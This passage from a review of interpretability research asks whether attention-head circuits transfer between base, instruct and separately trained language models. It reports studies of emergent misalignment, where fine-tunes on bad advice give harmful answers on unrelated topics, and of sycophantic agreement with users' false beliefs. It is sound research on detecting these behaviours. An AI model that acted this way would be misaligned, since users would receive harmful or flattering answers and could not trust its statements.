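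Ablating the five context heads also moved the instruct models' answers by less than half as many points as it moved the base models'. Pandere and colleagues think this is because instruct models seldom follow the false sentence even without ablation, which leaves less of an effect to remove. The proportions mostly support this explanation. In Gemma, the ablation removed 95% of prompt-following in the base model and 92% in the instruct model. In Llama, it removed 46% and 38%. The heads therefore seem to account for a similar share of prompt-following in both versions, but anyone who set a steering strength or an alarm threshold on the base model would have to set it again for the instruct model.

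The team gave the base and instruct versions identical plain text without a chat template, the markup that marks which text comes from the user. This made the comparison clean, but people rarely use instruct models without a template. The team also did not report taking a finished tool from a base model and measuring how well it worked in the instruct version.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, transferred circuits between base and instruct models, with mixed results. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. They put a sentence about a slot machine, containing a low or a high number, before each of 100 factual questions that had nine numerical answers each. The control was the same sentence with the number replaced by a string of X's. They then looked for the connections through which the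 number affects the difference between the correct answer's logit and the anchor's.

Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of connections in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or the instruct version of either. The base and instruct circuits overlapped by 0.47 to 0.49, while the circuits for low and high numbers within a single model overlapped by 0.49 to 0.55. Instruction tuning thus changed the list of connections only slightly more than switching from a low to a high number did.

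The next table shows how much of the number's influence a circuit accounted for in each model. A score of 1 means the circuit accounted for all of it, and random connections scored about 0. The "relative" is the base or instruct version of the same model.

| Model under test | Low number, own circuit | Low number, relative's circuit | High number, own circuit | High number, relative's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
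| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The related model's circuit mostly worked for high numbers. For low numbers, it lost much of the effect in three models and greatly overshot it in the fourth. The overlaps were nearly the same in every case, so they could not have predicted these failures.

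Some of the failures may be due more to the unreliability of small circuits than to instruction tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own circuit for low numbers scored 0.41 on low numbers, while its circuit for high numbers scored 0.81 on them. If a model's own circuit is that unreliable, a low score for a borrowed one is little evidence of a real change. The clearest case of a real change is Qwen2.5-7B, where both of the model's own circuits worked well on low numbers (0.92 and 0.99) and only the one from the instruct model failed.

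Owusu and colleagues also averaged the scores over circuits of all sizes, from almost no connections to all of them. On this average, the borrowed circuits scored above 0.90 in every case, while random connections scored 0.25 to 0.33. However, circuits that keep more than a fifth of the connections account for four fifths of the average, so it is a poor measure of circuits small enough to build a tool on. Owusu and colleagues advise that interventions may need to be checked again after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. That seems right to me as a rule for connections, where Pandere and colleagues also found less overlap than for heads.

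A tool that uses many heads at once seems to transfer better. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave every head a "Truth Score", which is the accuracy on held-out examples of a probe trained to tell truthful answers from hallucinated ones using the head's output at the last token of the answer. They compared Vicuna-7B (the version built on Llama 2) with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which other developers had made from it by adding image input. They did the same for Qwen2.5-7B and two multimodal models derived from it.

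Within each family, the scores of heads at the same index correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. When the team probed the Vicuna models with different text and image datasets, the correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. Between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which share no pretrained weights, the correlation was 0.04 to 0.08. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also found a near-zero correlation between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using a quite different measure.

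A probe shows that a head's output contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Choi and colleagues also used the scores to turn up the output of high-scoring heads and turn down the rest, then measured what share of the objects in the models' image descriptions were not in the image. In LLaVA-1.5, this share fell from 7.0% to 5.4% with the base model's scores, and to 6.2% with LLaVA-1.5's own scores. The base model's scores also did better than the model's own in LLaVA-NeXT. They did slightly worse in one Qwen model, and in the other they raised the share from 5.3% to 5.9%. These effects are small and come from only 500 images, but using the base model's scores instead of searching for heads in the descendant made the results little or no worse.

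They attribute this to how little fine-tuning changes the attention weights. The average difference was about 0.03 within the Vicuna family and about 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Only the first number is informative, because the second compares heads whose numbering is arbitrary and would be large for any two separately trained models. They also say the truthful heads survive because they are in the middle and late layers, which change least, and note that 80% of LLaVA-1.5's top 20 heads are in layers 10 to 31. But those layers make up 69% of the model, so the heads are barely concentrated there.

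### Several kinds of training from one starting point

Comparisons between a released base model and its instruct version can't show which part of the training did what. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, therefore trained nine versions of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and asked how each handled a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. They used three methods:

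- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score better than the others.

For six of the nine versions, the researchers disabled each of the 336 attention heads one at a time and listed the eight whose removal hurt the behaviour most. They ran this search from scratch for each version.

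| Training | Change in how often the model follows the prompt | Of the starting model's top 8 heads, still in the top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, two recipes | +1.1 and +3.6 points | 8 and 8 |
| SFT without conflicts | +2.5 points | 7 |
| SFT with some conflicts | +4.4 points | 7 |
| SFT mostly on conflicts | +6.2 points | 7 |
| DPO | +8.7 points | 7 |

On prompts like those in its training data, the DPO version improved far more, from 59% to 96%. Three more DPO runs with different random seeds also kept seven heads each. In a 3-billion-parameter model, every version searched kept all eight heads.

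The high overlap is more informative because the eight conflict heads matter much less for recalling a fact without a conflicting prompt. None of them were among the top eight heads for that recall task, and removing them cut the logit difference by 0.35 there, compared with 6.76 on the conflict task.

Gupta and Gupta also estimated the direction in the starting model's activations that separates following the prompt from following memory. Subtracting it from the activations of the DPO version cut prompt-following by 28 points compared with subtracting a random direction of the same size, and by 41 points in the version trained mostly on conflicts. Adding it to the starting model's activations recovered 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects. The direction therefore still worked in models trained from the one where it was found, but its effect there was not very specific. Subtracting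 it also made the model give no clear answer more often (41% of cases, against 27% with a random direction).

The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows only what later training does to heads that may have come from instruction tuning. The heads stayed the same after GRPO, which is unsurprising because GRPO hardly changed the behaviour. The DPO result is more informative because DPO did change the behaviour.

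In both of those studies, the starting model already showed the behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) examines a behaviour that appears after fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area starts giving harmful answers in unrelated areas. Haseeb and Tahir trained three LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations of extreme sports. All three gave misaligned answers to roughly 27% to 35% of prompts outside their training topics.

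For each version, they estimated the direction in layer 23 that separates misaligned from aligned answers. They ranked 368 heads by copying each head's output, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original and measuring how far this moved the original along that direction. Three heads, L21.H1, L21.H4 and L18.H3, ranked in the top five for all three versions.

Next, they replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model while it wrote its answers.

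| Training topic | Misaligned answers, unchanged | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Finally, Haseeb and Tahir patched the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another, using fixed answers rather than new ones. The patched outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The finance and sports heads were almost interchangeable, while the medical heads worked less well in the finance model.

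These results suggest that shared starting weights tend to lead different fine-tunes to use the same heads, even for a behaviour that none of them inherited outright. But the three runs also shared the same settings and optimizer seed, and the answers used to define their directions all came from the medical model. That would tend to make the three directions, and so the three lists of heads, more alike. The tests of generated answers also used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each.

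### Why the chat format can mislead

Models often abandon a correct answer when the user wrongly suggests another, for example by saying "I think the answer is B". People usually attribute this to alignment training, which would suggest that the attention heads responsible are new in the instruct model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested that idea on multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer by the model.

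In the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs from a run without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Some of the eight heads are "readers", which attend most often to the letter that the cue suggests. The others are "writers", which have a large effect on the answer but mostly attend elsewhere.

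Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the instruct model hardly changed the instruct model's tendency to follow cues. If alignment had built that tendency into those weights, the copying should have removed it. But the copied heads still received their inputs from the instruct model's other layers, so the test shows only that the difference between the models does not lie in those particular weights.

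The apparent difference between base and instruct models depended largely on the prompt format. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. As a result, tuning seemed to make models more suggestible in four cases. When Gupta and colleagues gave both versions plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Someone who looked for the circuit in a base model using chat format might wrongly conclude that it wasn't there.

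Tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without any cues was enough to activate the circuit in the chat format. The tuned model changed its answers in response to cues as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Restoring the eight heads found in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers in these new models, while restoring random heads undid at most 3%. The head list therefore transferred between separate fine-tunes of the same base model without a new search.

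In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more than eight heads, and on tasks other than multiple choice the circuit contributed only modestly.

### Which kinds of training add heads

Further training on conversations, preference pairs and images left most of the important heads where they were. The best evidence that training can add heads to a circuit comes from models fine-tuned on arithmetic. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found 175 heads in each, compared with 72 in Llama-7B. The two 175-head circuits closely resembled each other, so it made little difference whether the training used LoRA or adjusted all the weights.

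Of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit, 54 have the same role in Goat-7B's circuit. Another five have a different role, including L18.H3 and L18.H28, which are value fetchers in Llama-7B and position transmitters in Goat-7B. If only those 54 count as shared, the Jaccard overlap is 54/193, or 0.28. By Pandere and colleagues' rule, that would count as rewiring, even though the Llama-7B circuit still achieves 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy. A difference in size lowers the Jaccard overlap, and circuits of 72 and 175 heads can't score above 0.41 even if one contains the other.

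It is also uncertain how many of the extra heads were new. Path patching gives no natural cut-off, so the team chose how many heads to keep before pruning, 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for each of the arithmetic models. They also ran Goat-7B's circuit in Llama-7B, where it got 77% right, while Llama-7B's own circuit and the full Llama-7B each got 66%. The extra heads were evidently of some use for the task before any arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may come from leaving out heads that work against the right answer. Either way, arithmetic training seems to have led the models to make more use of heads that already had some of the ability.

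Reinforcement learning has so far seemed to change how strongly models use a circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of two openly documented model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The cues' influence grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. They then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in the six layers just below the first reader head. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved its influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, so much of the change came from attention in layers that feed the circuit. In Tulu-3, though, swapping attention patterns in some random sets of layers had just as large an effect when the set included the main writer head's layer, so the change is not confined to those six layers.

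These results don't show what happens when developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length. Gupta and Gupta's GRPO runs lasted 200 steps, mostly on ordinary question answering, and barely changed the behaviour under study. Longer training on hard problems could bring in heads that the starting model hardly used, as arithmetic training may have done in Llama-7B. After such training, the original list of heads is still worth testing first, but it is more likely to be incomplete.

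## Models of the same architecture trained separately

There is no reason to expect heads with the same function to have the same head number in separately trained models. They may still develop at similar depths, because both models learn the same task with the same architecture. The cleanest test is to train one architecture many times on the same data, changing only the random seed.

### Matching heads across random seeds

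Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small transformers. They varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model had MLP blocks, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). They trained each of the 24 combinations with 50 random seeds. The other ten models used the GPT-2 small architecture, five with each optimizer. At 124 million parameters, these were the largest in the study.

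They compared the models as follows:

1. Run two models on the same 100 prompts and record every head's attention pattern, meaning the share of attention that each token gives to itself and to each earlier token.
2. Take a head h in the first model and a head g in the same layer of the second. Compute the cosine similarity of their attention patterns and average it over the prompts to get s(h, g). Identical patterns score 1, and heads that never attend to the same tokens score 0.
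3. Keep the best match for h among all the heads in that layer.
4. Repeat with every other seed and average the results.

In symbols,

stability of h = average over the other models of [ max over g in the same layer of s(h, g) ]

Step 3 searches the whole layer, so the arbitrary numbering of heads doesn't affect the result. Attention patterns also mean the same thing in every model, unlike the heads' output vectors, because two models may encode the same information in different directions.

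In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer of a model trained from a different seed, most heads' attention patterns still matched best at the same depth, although middle-layer heads matched neighbouring layers more often.

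The dip in the middle is hard to interpret because each head's score is its best match among 8 or more candidates. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers closely resemble others in the same layer, while middle-layer heads are the most distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer attend in much the same way, each will have a good match in another model even if it has no individual counterpart there. A fairer score would subtract how much a head resembles the others in its own layer. Without that correction, the 1.0 in the first layer is weak evidence that particular heads recur, and the 0.70 in the fifth could still reflect a real correspondence.

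Idle heads, which no circuit would include, may also lower the average over all heads. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer in which ablating either of two heads had almost no effect. The weights of these heads were about as large as those of the active heads, and they differed between seeds because nothing in training pushed the heads towards a particular function.

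To check whether unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues took one model of each design, zeroed its heads one at a time, and measured how much worse it predicted text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than the others in their layer, but the correlations were small and noisy, and each covers only the 8 to 16 heads of one layer.

The choice of optimizer made a clearer difference. Half of the designs used Adam, a standard optimizer, and half used AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the designs without MLP blocks, and the models predicted text about as well as with Adam. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with a correlation of −0.51 in the GPT-2-sized models trained with Adam and −0.82 in those trained with AdamW. Smaller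 weights may explain AdamW's advantage, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Two developers who train the same architecture differently could get heads that match less well than those from two seeds trained by one developer.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, partly because of how the score is calculated. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads match at that position. Two heads that each attend to a single token at every position, and never to the same one after the first position, would therefore score 0.2 on a five-token prompt but only 0.02 on a fifty-token prompt.

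Bali and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the residual stream's stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. A CKA score and a cosine similarity between attention patterns are on different scales, so a higher number for the residual stream is weak evidence that it is more stable. CKA also ignores rotations, so a probe trained on one model's residual stream would still need refitting for each new model.

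Their broader worry is that a published circuit may be an accident of one training run. The results partly support this for individual heads in the middle layers, which in GPT-2 small include the S-inhibition heads. They are weaker evidence about circuits, because a similar attention pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing the same job. Bali and colleagues had five retrained copies of GPT-2 small for each optimizer, but they didn't look for the IOI circuit in them.

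### An English and a Chinese model

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the IOI circuit in a separately trained model with GPT-2 small's architecture. They used a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese language model, which its developers had trained to imitate a larger model. It has the same number of layers, heads and parameters as GPT-2 small but was trained on Chinese text. This is a harder test than retraining with a new random seed because the data and the language differ too.

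They translated the IOI sentences into Chinese and had native speakers check them. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other name in 99.5% of cases, and CPM did so in 84.5%. The correct name was the most likely next token in 97.5% of cases for GPT-2 small and 57.5% for CPM. They then used path patching and found previous token, duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads in both models. The table compares some of the CPM heads they identified with Wang and colleagues' list for GPT-2 small.

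| Role | GPT-2 small | CPM |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | L7.H3, L7.H9, L8.H6, L8.H10 | L7.H0 |
| Name mover | L9.H6, L9.H9, L10.H0 | L8.H9, L9.H10, L11.H7 |
| Lowers the logit of a name | L10.H7, L11.H10 (negative name movers) | L11.H2 (copy suppression) |

No role is filled by the same head in both models, but the corresponding heads are in nearby layers. Ablating L7.H0, the S-inhibition head, made the name movers promote both names instead of only the correct one, as expected for that role. The roles are less clear-cut in CPM, where L11.H7 copies both names even without ablation. This might be one reason for CPM's lower accuracy.

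The last row shows the difference Zhang and colleagues found between the two circuits. GPT-2 small has negative name movers, which hurt performance on this task by lowering the logit of the correct name. CPM has none, but it has a copy suppression head, which helps performance by lowering the logit of the repeated name. This head takes its information directly from the duplicate token heads.

This difference may be smaller than the labels make it seem. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses "copy suppression" for both cases, and describes such a head as lowering the score of whichever earlier word the model is already about to repeat. In GPT-2 small, that is mostly the correct name. In the Pythia models, both names are strong candidates by then, and the head lowers the score of the one that occurs more often, which is the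 wrong one. If CPM works the same way, the two models have the same kind of head, and its effect differs because the rest of the model differs. A comparison by role would then find a mismatch if role means the head's effect on the answer, and a match if it means the rule the head follows.

The study is good evidence that the main roles recur. But Zhang and colleagues looked for the heads that Wang and colleagues had described, using the same tests, which made it easier to confirm the known algorithm than to discover a different one. They also report no faithfulness score for the Chinese circuit. Given CPM's weaker performance, it would be useful to know how much of its behaviour these heads explain.

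### How heads change jobs during training

Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each of which has 154 public checkpoints. For each of four simple tasks, they used EAP-IG at these checkpoints to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks included IOI and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

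A head's position turned out to be an unreliable guide to its function. In Pythia-160M, L4.H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The list of heads that Tigges and colleagues identified in this model, reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), gives L4.H6 as an induction head and L8.H2, L8.H10, L9.H4 and L10.H7 as the name movers. Successor heads make the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Late in training, L5.H9 lost its role as the main successor head, while L11.H0, six layers later in the 12-layer model, became stronger in that role. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout.

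A later checkpoint is trained from an earlier one, so these are models with shared weights. Even so, a list of the heads in a circuit can become outdated after hundreds of billions of additional tokens. The fine-tuned models that kept the same heads in the circuit had mostly received much less further training.

To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, and the name movers and copy suppression heads set the logits. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that currently had these roles and computed

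share = effect of ablating the heads with the expected role / effect of ablating all components that could influence the same step

For the second step, for example, the denominator is the effect of everything upstream of the name movers. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The same three steps also accounted for much of the behaviour in every Pythia size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models don't share pretrained weights, so the result is directly relevant to transfer between separately trained models.

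Other properties of the circuits varied with model size. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the average number of components, depending on the task. Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, though the larger models did. The components in a circuit also changed less during training in larger models.

The search method probably causes some of the apparent turnover between checkpoints. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that edge attribution patching, the simpler predecessor of EAP-IG, returned different IOI circuits for the same model when only the names in the sentences changed. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences for IOI. The changes in L4.H6 and L5.H9 are better evidence of real turnover because the researchers tracked what each head did, not just whether the search returned it.

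The evidence for a lasting algorithm is also incomplete. With a share of 50%, another procedure could be operating alongside the known one, and all the models come from one family and were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might give different results.

In Pythia, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. For their seed study, Bali and colleagues trained their 2-, 4- and 8-layer models on a dataset of 2 billion tokens and their GPT-2-sized models on one of 9 billion. If heads develop on a similar schedule in these models, training ended for many of them when such heads were only beginning to form. Longer training might then have made the middle layers either more similar or more different.

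### Evidence that the roles differ

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reaches a less encouraging conclusion from three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Two of them, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP block with 64 small networks and uses eight of them for each token. Xu chose attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in how often the correct name was the model's top answer.

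| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (share correct) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The largest drop in accuracy comes from a different group in each model, so Xu concludes that even the type of head responsible varies between models.

I think this overstates the difference. GPT-2 small's name movers would hardly count as part of the circuit by Xu's test, because backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Something similar may be happening in Pythia 1B. Removing the name movers there did no harm. Removing the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy by 33 points, and removing both groups cut it by 53 points and made the model favour the wrong name. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads left the top answer almost unchanged but reduced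 the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Heads that attend to the repeated name therefore mattered in all three models. But how much each group mattered clearly varied, so an edit that depends on one group would have very different effects in the three models.

The baseline in Xu's single-author preprint also has a problem. Xu found that GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the other in only 57% of cases, whereas Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found more than 99% on very similar sentences. The most likely explanation is an error in Xu's set-up for GPT-2, which makes the preprint's other figures less reliable.

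### When the decisive head is in the first layer

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) studies IOI, induction and factual recall in three sizes each of Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For IOI, Venkatesh zeroed the value vectors of one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the logit difference fell. In Pythia, the top heads were around the middle of the network, in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32. In Qwen2.5, the top head moved from one end of the network to the other across the three sizes.

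| Model | Number of layers | Layer of the top head | Logit difference before ablation | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 (the last) | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 (the first) | 1.37 | −1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 (the first) | 0.79 | 0.08 |

Venkatesh interprets this as the circuit reorganizing above a certain model size. He also attributes the large effect of a single ablation to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't. If the circuit really moved from the last layer to the first, a claim that it sits at the same depth across models would be completely wrong even within one model family.

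But the ablation can't show that, partly because it removed more than one head. With grouped-query attention, zeroing one set of values disables every head that shares it. The top five heads in the 1.5B model, L0.H6 to L0.H10, all belong to one group of six, which is half of the layer's 12 heads. In the 7B model, each group has seven of the layer's 28 heads. Venkatesh reports that one ablation was enough to do 80% of the possible damage in Qwen2.5, compared with two to five in Pythia, but each Qwen ablation removed six or seven heads rather than one.

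Ablations in early layers are also harder to interpret because all later layers depend on them. If an ablation garbles the first layer's output, the name movers may fail even though they are intact and the removed heads had nothing to do with names. As a control, Venkatesh removed a randomly chosen head from the middle of the network, which did no harm. This doesn't address the problem, because the relevant comparison is with other heads in the first layer. Xu made that comparison on a different task, continuing sequences such as days of the week. In OLMo 1B, ablating the selected heads, which were in the first layer, cut accuracy by 81 points, while ablating random heads from the same layer cut it by 57.5 points on average.

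Venkatesh's results on factual recall suggest that the first-layer group is not specific to IOI. Disabling the same group in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced accuracy on prompts such as "The capital of France is" to 1.7%, even though naming a capital does not require working out which of two names occurs twice. The same head ranks highest for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh counts as a sign of stability, but a head that the model needs for almost everything would give the same result.

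In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed attention heads in instruct models from the Llama and Qwen families and found a few "universal heads" in the first two layers that several unrelated abilities depend on. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing L0.H3 lowered scores by about 40 points in mathematics and 44 in coding. L0.H3 is in the same sharing group as the heads at the top of Venkatesh's IOI ranking for that model. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing one universal head made the model repeat a sentence from its own reasoning or return the same function for every programming question.

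The first layer may still have a real role. Two of GPT-2 small's duplicate token heads are in layer 0, and a first-layer head can detect that "John" occurs twice. The negative logit differences in the two smaller Qwen models may also point to such a role. A model that had lost the information about both names should score near zero, while one that could still copy names but no longer detect the repetition might give a higher logit to the name that occurred twice. But first-layer heads can't carry out the later steps, because those steps need information that the model hasn't computed yet. At most, Venkatesh found the start of the circuit in the larger models and the end of it in the smallest.

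Activation patching could separate these possibilities. An experimenter would run the Mary and John sentence, but replace the output of the group in layer 0 with its output from the version in which Mary hands over the drink. Because the replacement comes from a sentence of the same kind, the later layers should keep working. If the answer changed to "John", the group would be carrying information about which name is repeated. Applying the same patch to the other groups in layer 0 would show whether only one group carries that information. Finding the rest of the circuit would still require working backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues did.

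The Pythia results give another reason not to assume that the heads Venkatesh ranks highest make up the circuit. His top five heads for IOI in Pythia-160M are L8.H9, L7.H11, L3.H3, L1.H6 and L11.H3. None of them is among the name movers or induction heads that Tigges and colleagues identified in the same model for the same task. When two methods disagree this much about one model, a difference between two models could easily come from the method, particularly if researchers used a different method on each.

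## Instruction-tuned models from different developers

Two chat models of similar size from different developers usually differ in their starting weights, training text, instruction tuning and some details of their architecture. Since a different search method can also change the result, the most useful evidence comes from studies that ran one protocol on several models. These studies seem to conflict, because some found that each model has its own mechanism, while one found the same algorithm in models from three developers. Much, but not all, of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things.

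### Heads shared between tasks within one model

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues studied how models find facts in long documents, focusing on retrieval heads, which attend from the question to the passage that contains the answer. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US-listed companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and ran them on three open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

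For each model and task, the researchers ranked the retrieval heads, ablated the top ones, and measured the model's accuracy on all eight tasks. Within a model, ablating the heads for one task generally lowered accuracy on the others too, so the tasks seem to share a set of heads. The heads also carried the answer, since restoring their original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the probability the answer had lost. Restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not have this effect.

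Much less carried over between models. When removing the heads for a task was especially destructive in one model, removing the heads for the same task in another model was not reliably as destructive. After the researchers adjusted for the number of heads removed, one model's results explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another's. The models were more alike in which tasks were fragile, meaning which ones collapsed when retrieval heads were missing, with one model's results explaining 18% to 59% of the variation in another's. Anand and colleagues conclude that the models use different populations of heads but have the same weaknesses.

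The first of these results is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. If the eight tasks share most of their heads within each model, the eight groups of heads are nearly interchangeable. The remaining differences in how much damage they do could be mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate between models even if the models worked identically. The agreement about fragile tasks might reflect difficulty, since a task that all three models can barely do will probably fail first under any damage. Eight tasks are also very few for a correlation. If each task supplies one data point, chance would produce a figure of 50% or more about one time in twenty.

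Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found similar sharing within models in a larger set of twelve open models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The set includes both base and instruction-tuned models. The question was whether a model that agrees with a user's false belief (sycophancy) uses the same heads as when it assesses whether a statement is true. Pandey scored every head by

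w = ‖ W_O (v̄₊ − v̄₋) ‖

where v̄₊ and v̄₋ are the head's average value vectors at the last token under two conditions, and W_O converts them into the head's output. For sycophancy, the conditions are a user stating a wrong or a correct opinion. For factual judgement, they are false and true statements about other subjects. A high w means that the head's output changes a lot between the two conditions.

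In a model with N heads, Pandey took the top √N heads for each behaviour, so two random lists would share about one head.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads on each list | Heads on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 208 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 |

Across the twelve models, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads. Some of this overlap is not specific to truth. When Pandey replaced factual judgement in Gemma-2-2B with a question-answering task that didn't involve judging correctness, 5 of 15 heads still matched. Heads with large output weights may score high on almost any contrast. But setting the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed (69% before, 70% after).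 Accuracy in Qwen3-8B was also unchanged, but it was 50% both times, about what guessing would give, so this result is uninformative.

"Shared" here means shared between two behaviours in the same model. Pandey searched each model separately and did not match heads in one model to heads in another. The overlap between the two behaviours recurs in models from different developers. A researcher would still have to search a new model for its sycophancy heads, but could reasonably expect many of them to respond to false statements too.

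The same caution applies to Pandey's comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same pretrained weights. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of heads on both lists fell only from 57 to 51. This suggests that the relation persisted after the new training, but the counts alone don't show that the 51 heads are among the original 57.

### How deep the most important heads are

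Separately trained models could have corresponding heads at similar depths. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a student workshop paper, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that compare two numbers. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". All six were right at least 98% of the time.

They then patched one head's output at a time from a run where the answer is "Yes" into a run with the two numbers swapped. The table lists the top heads' patching scores and relative depths.

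| Model | Layers | Top head | Relative depth | Its score | Runner-up's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | L17.H1 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | L24.H5 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | L22.H5 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
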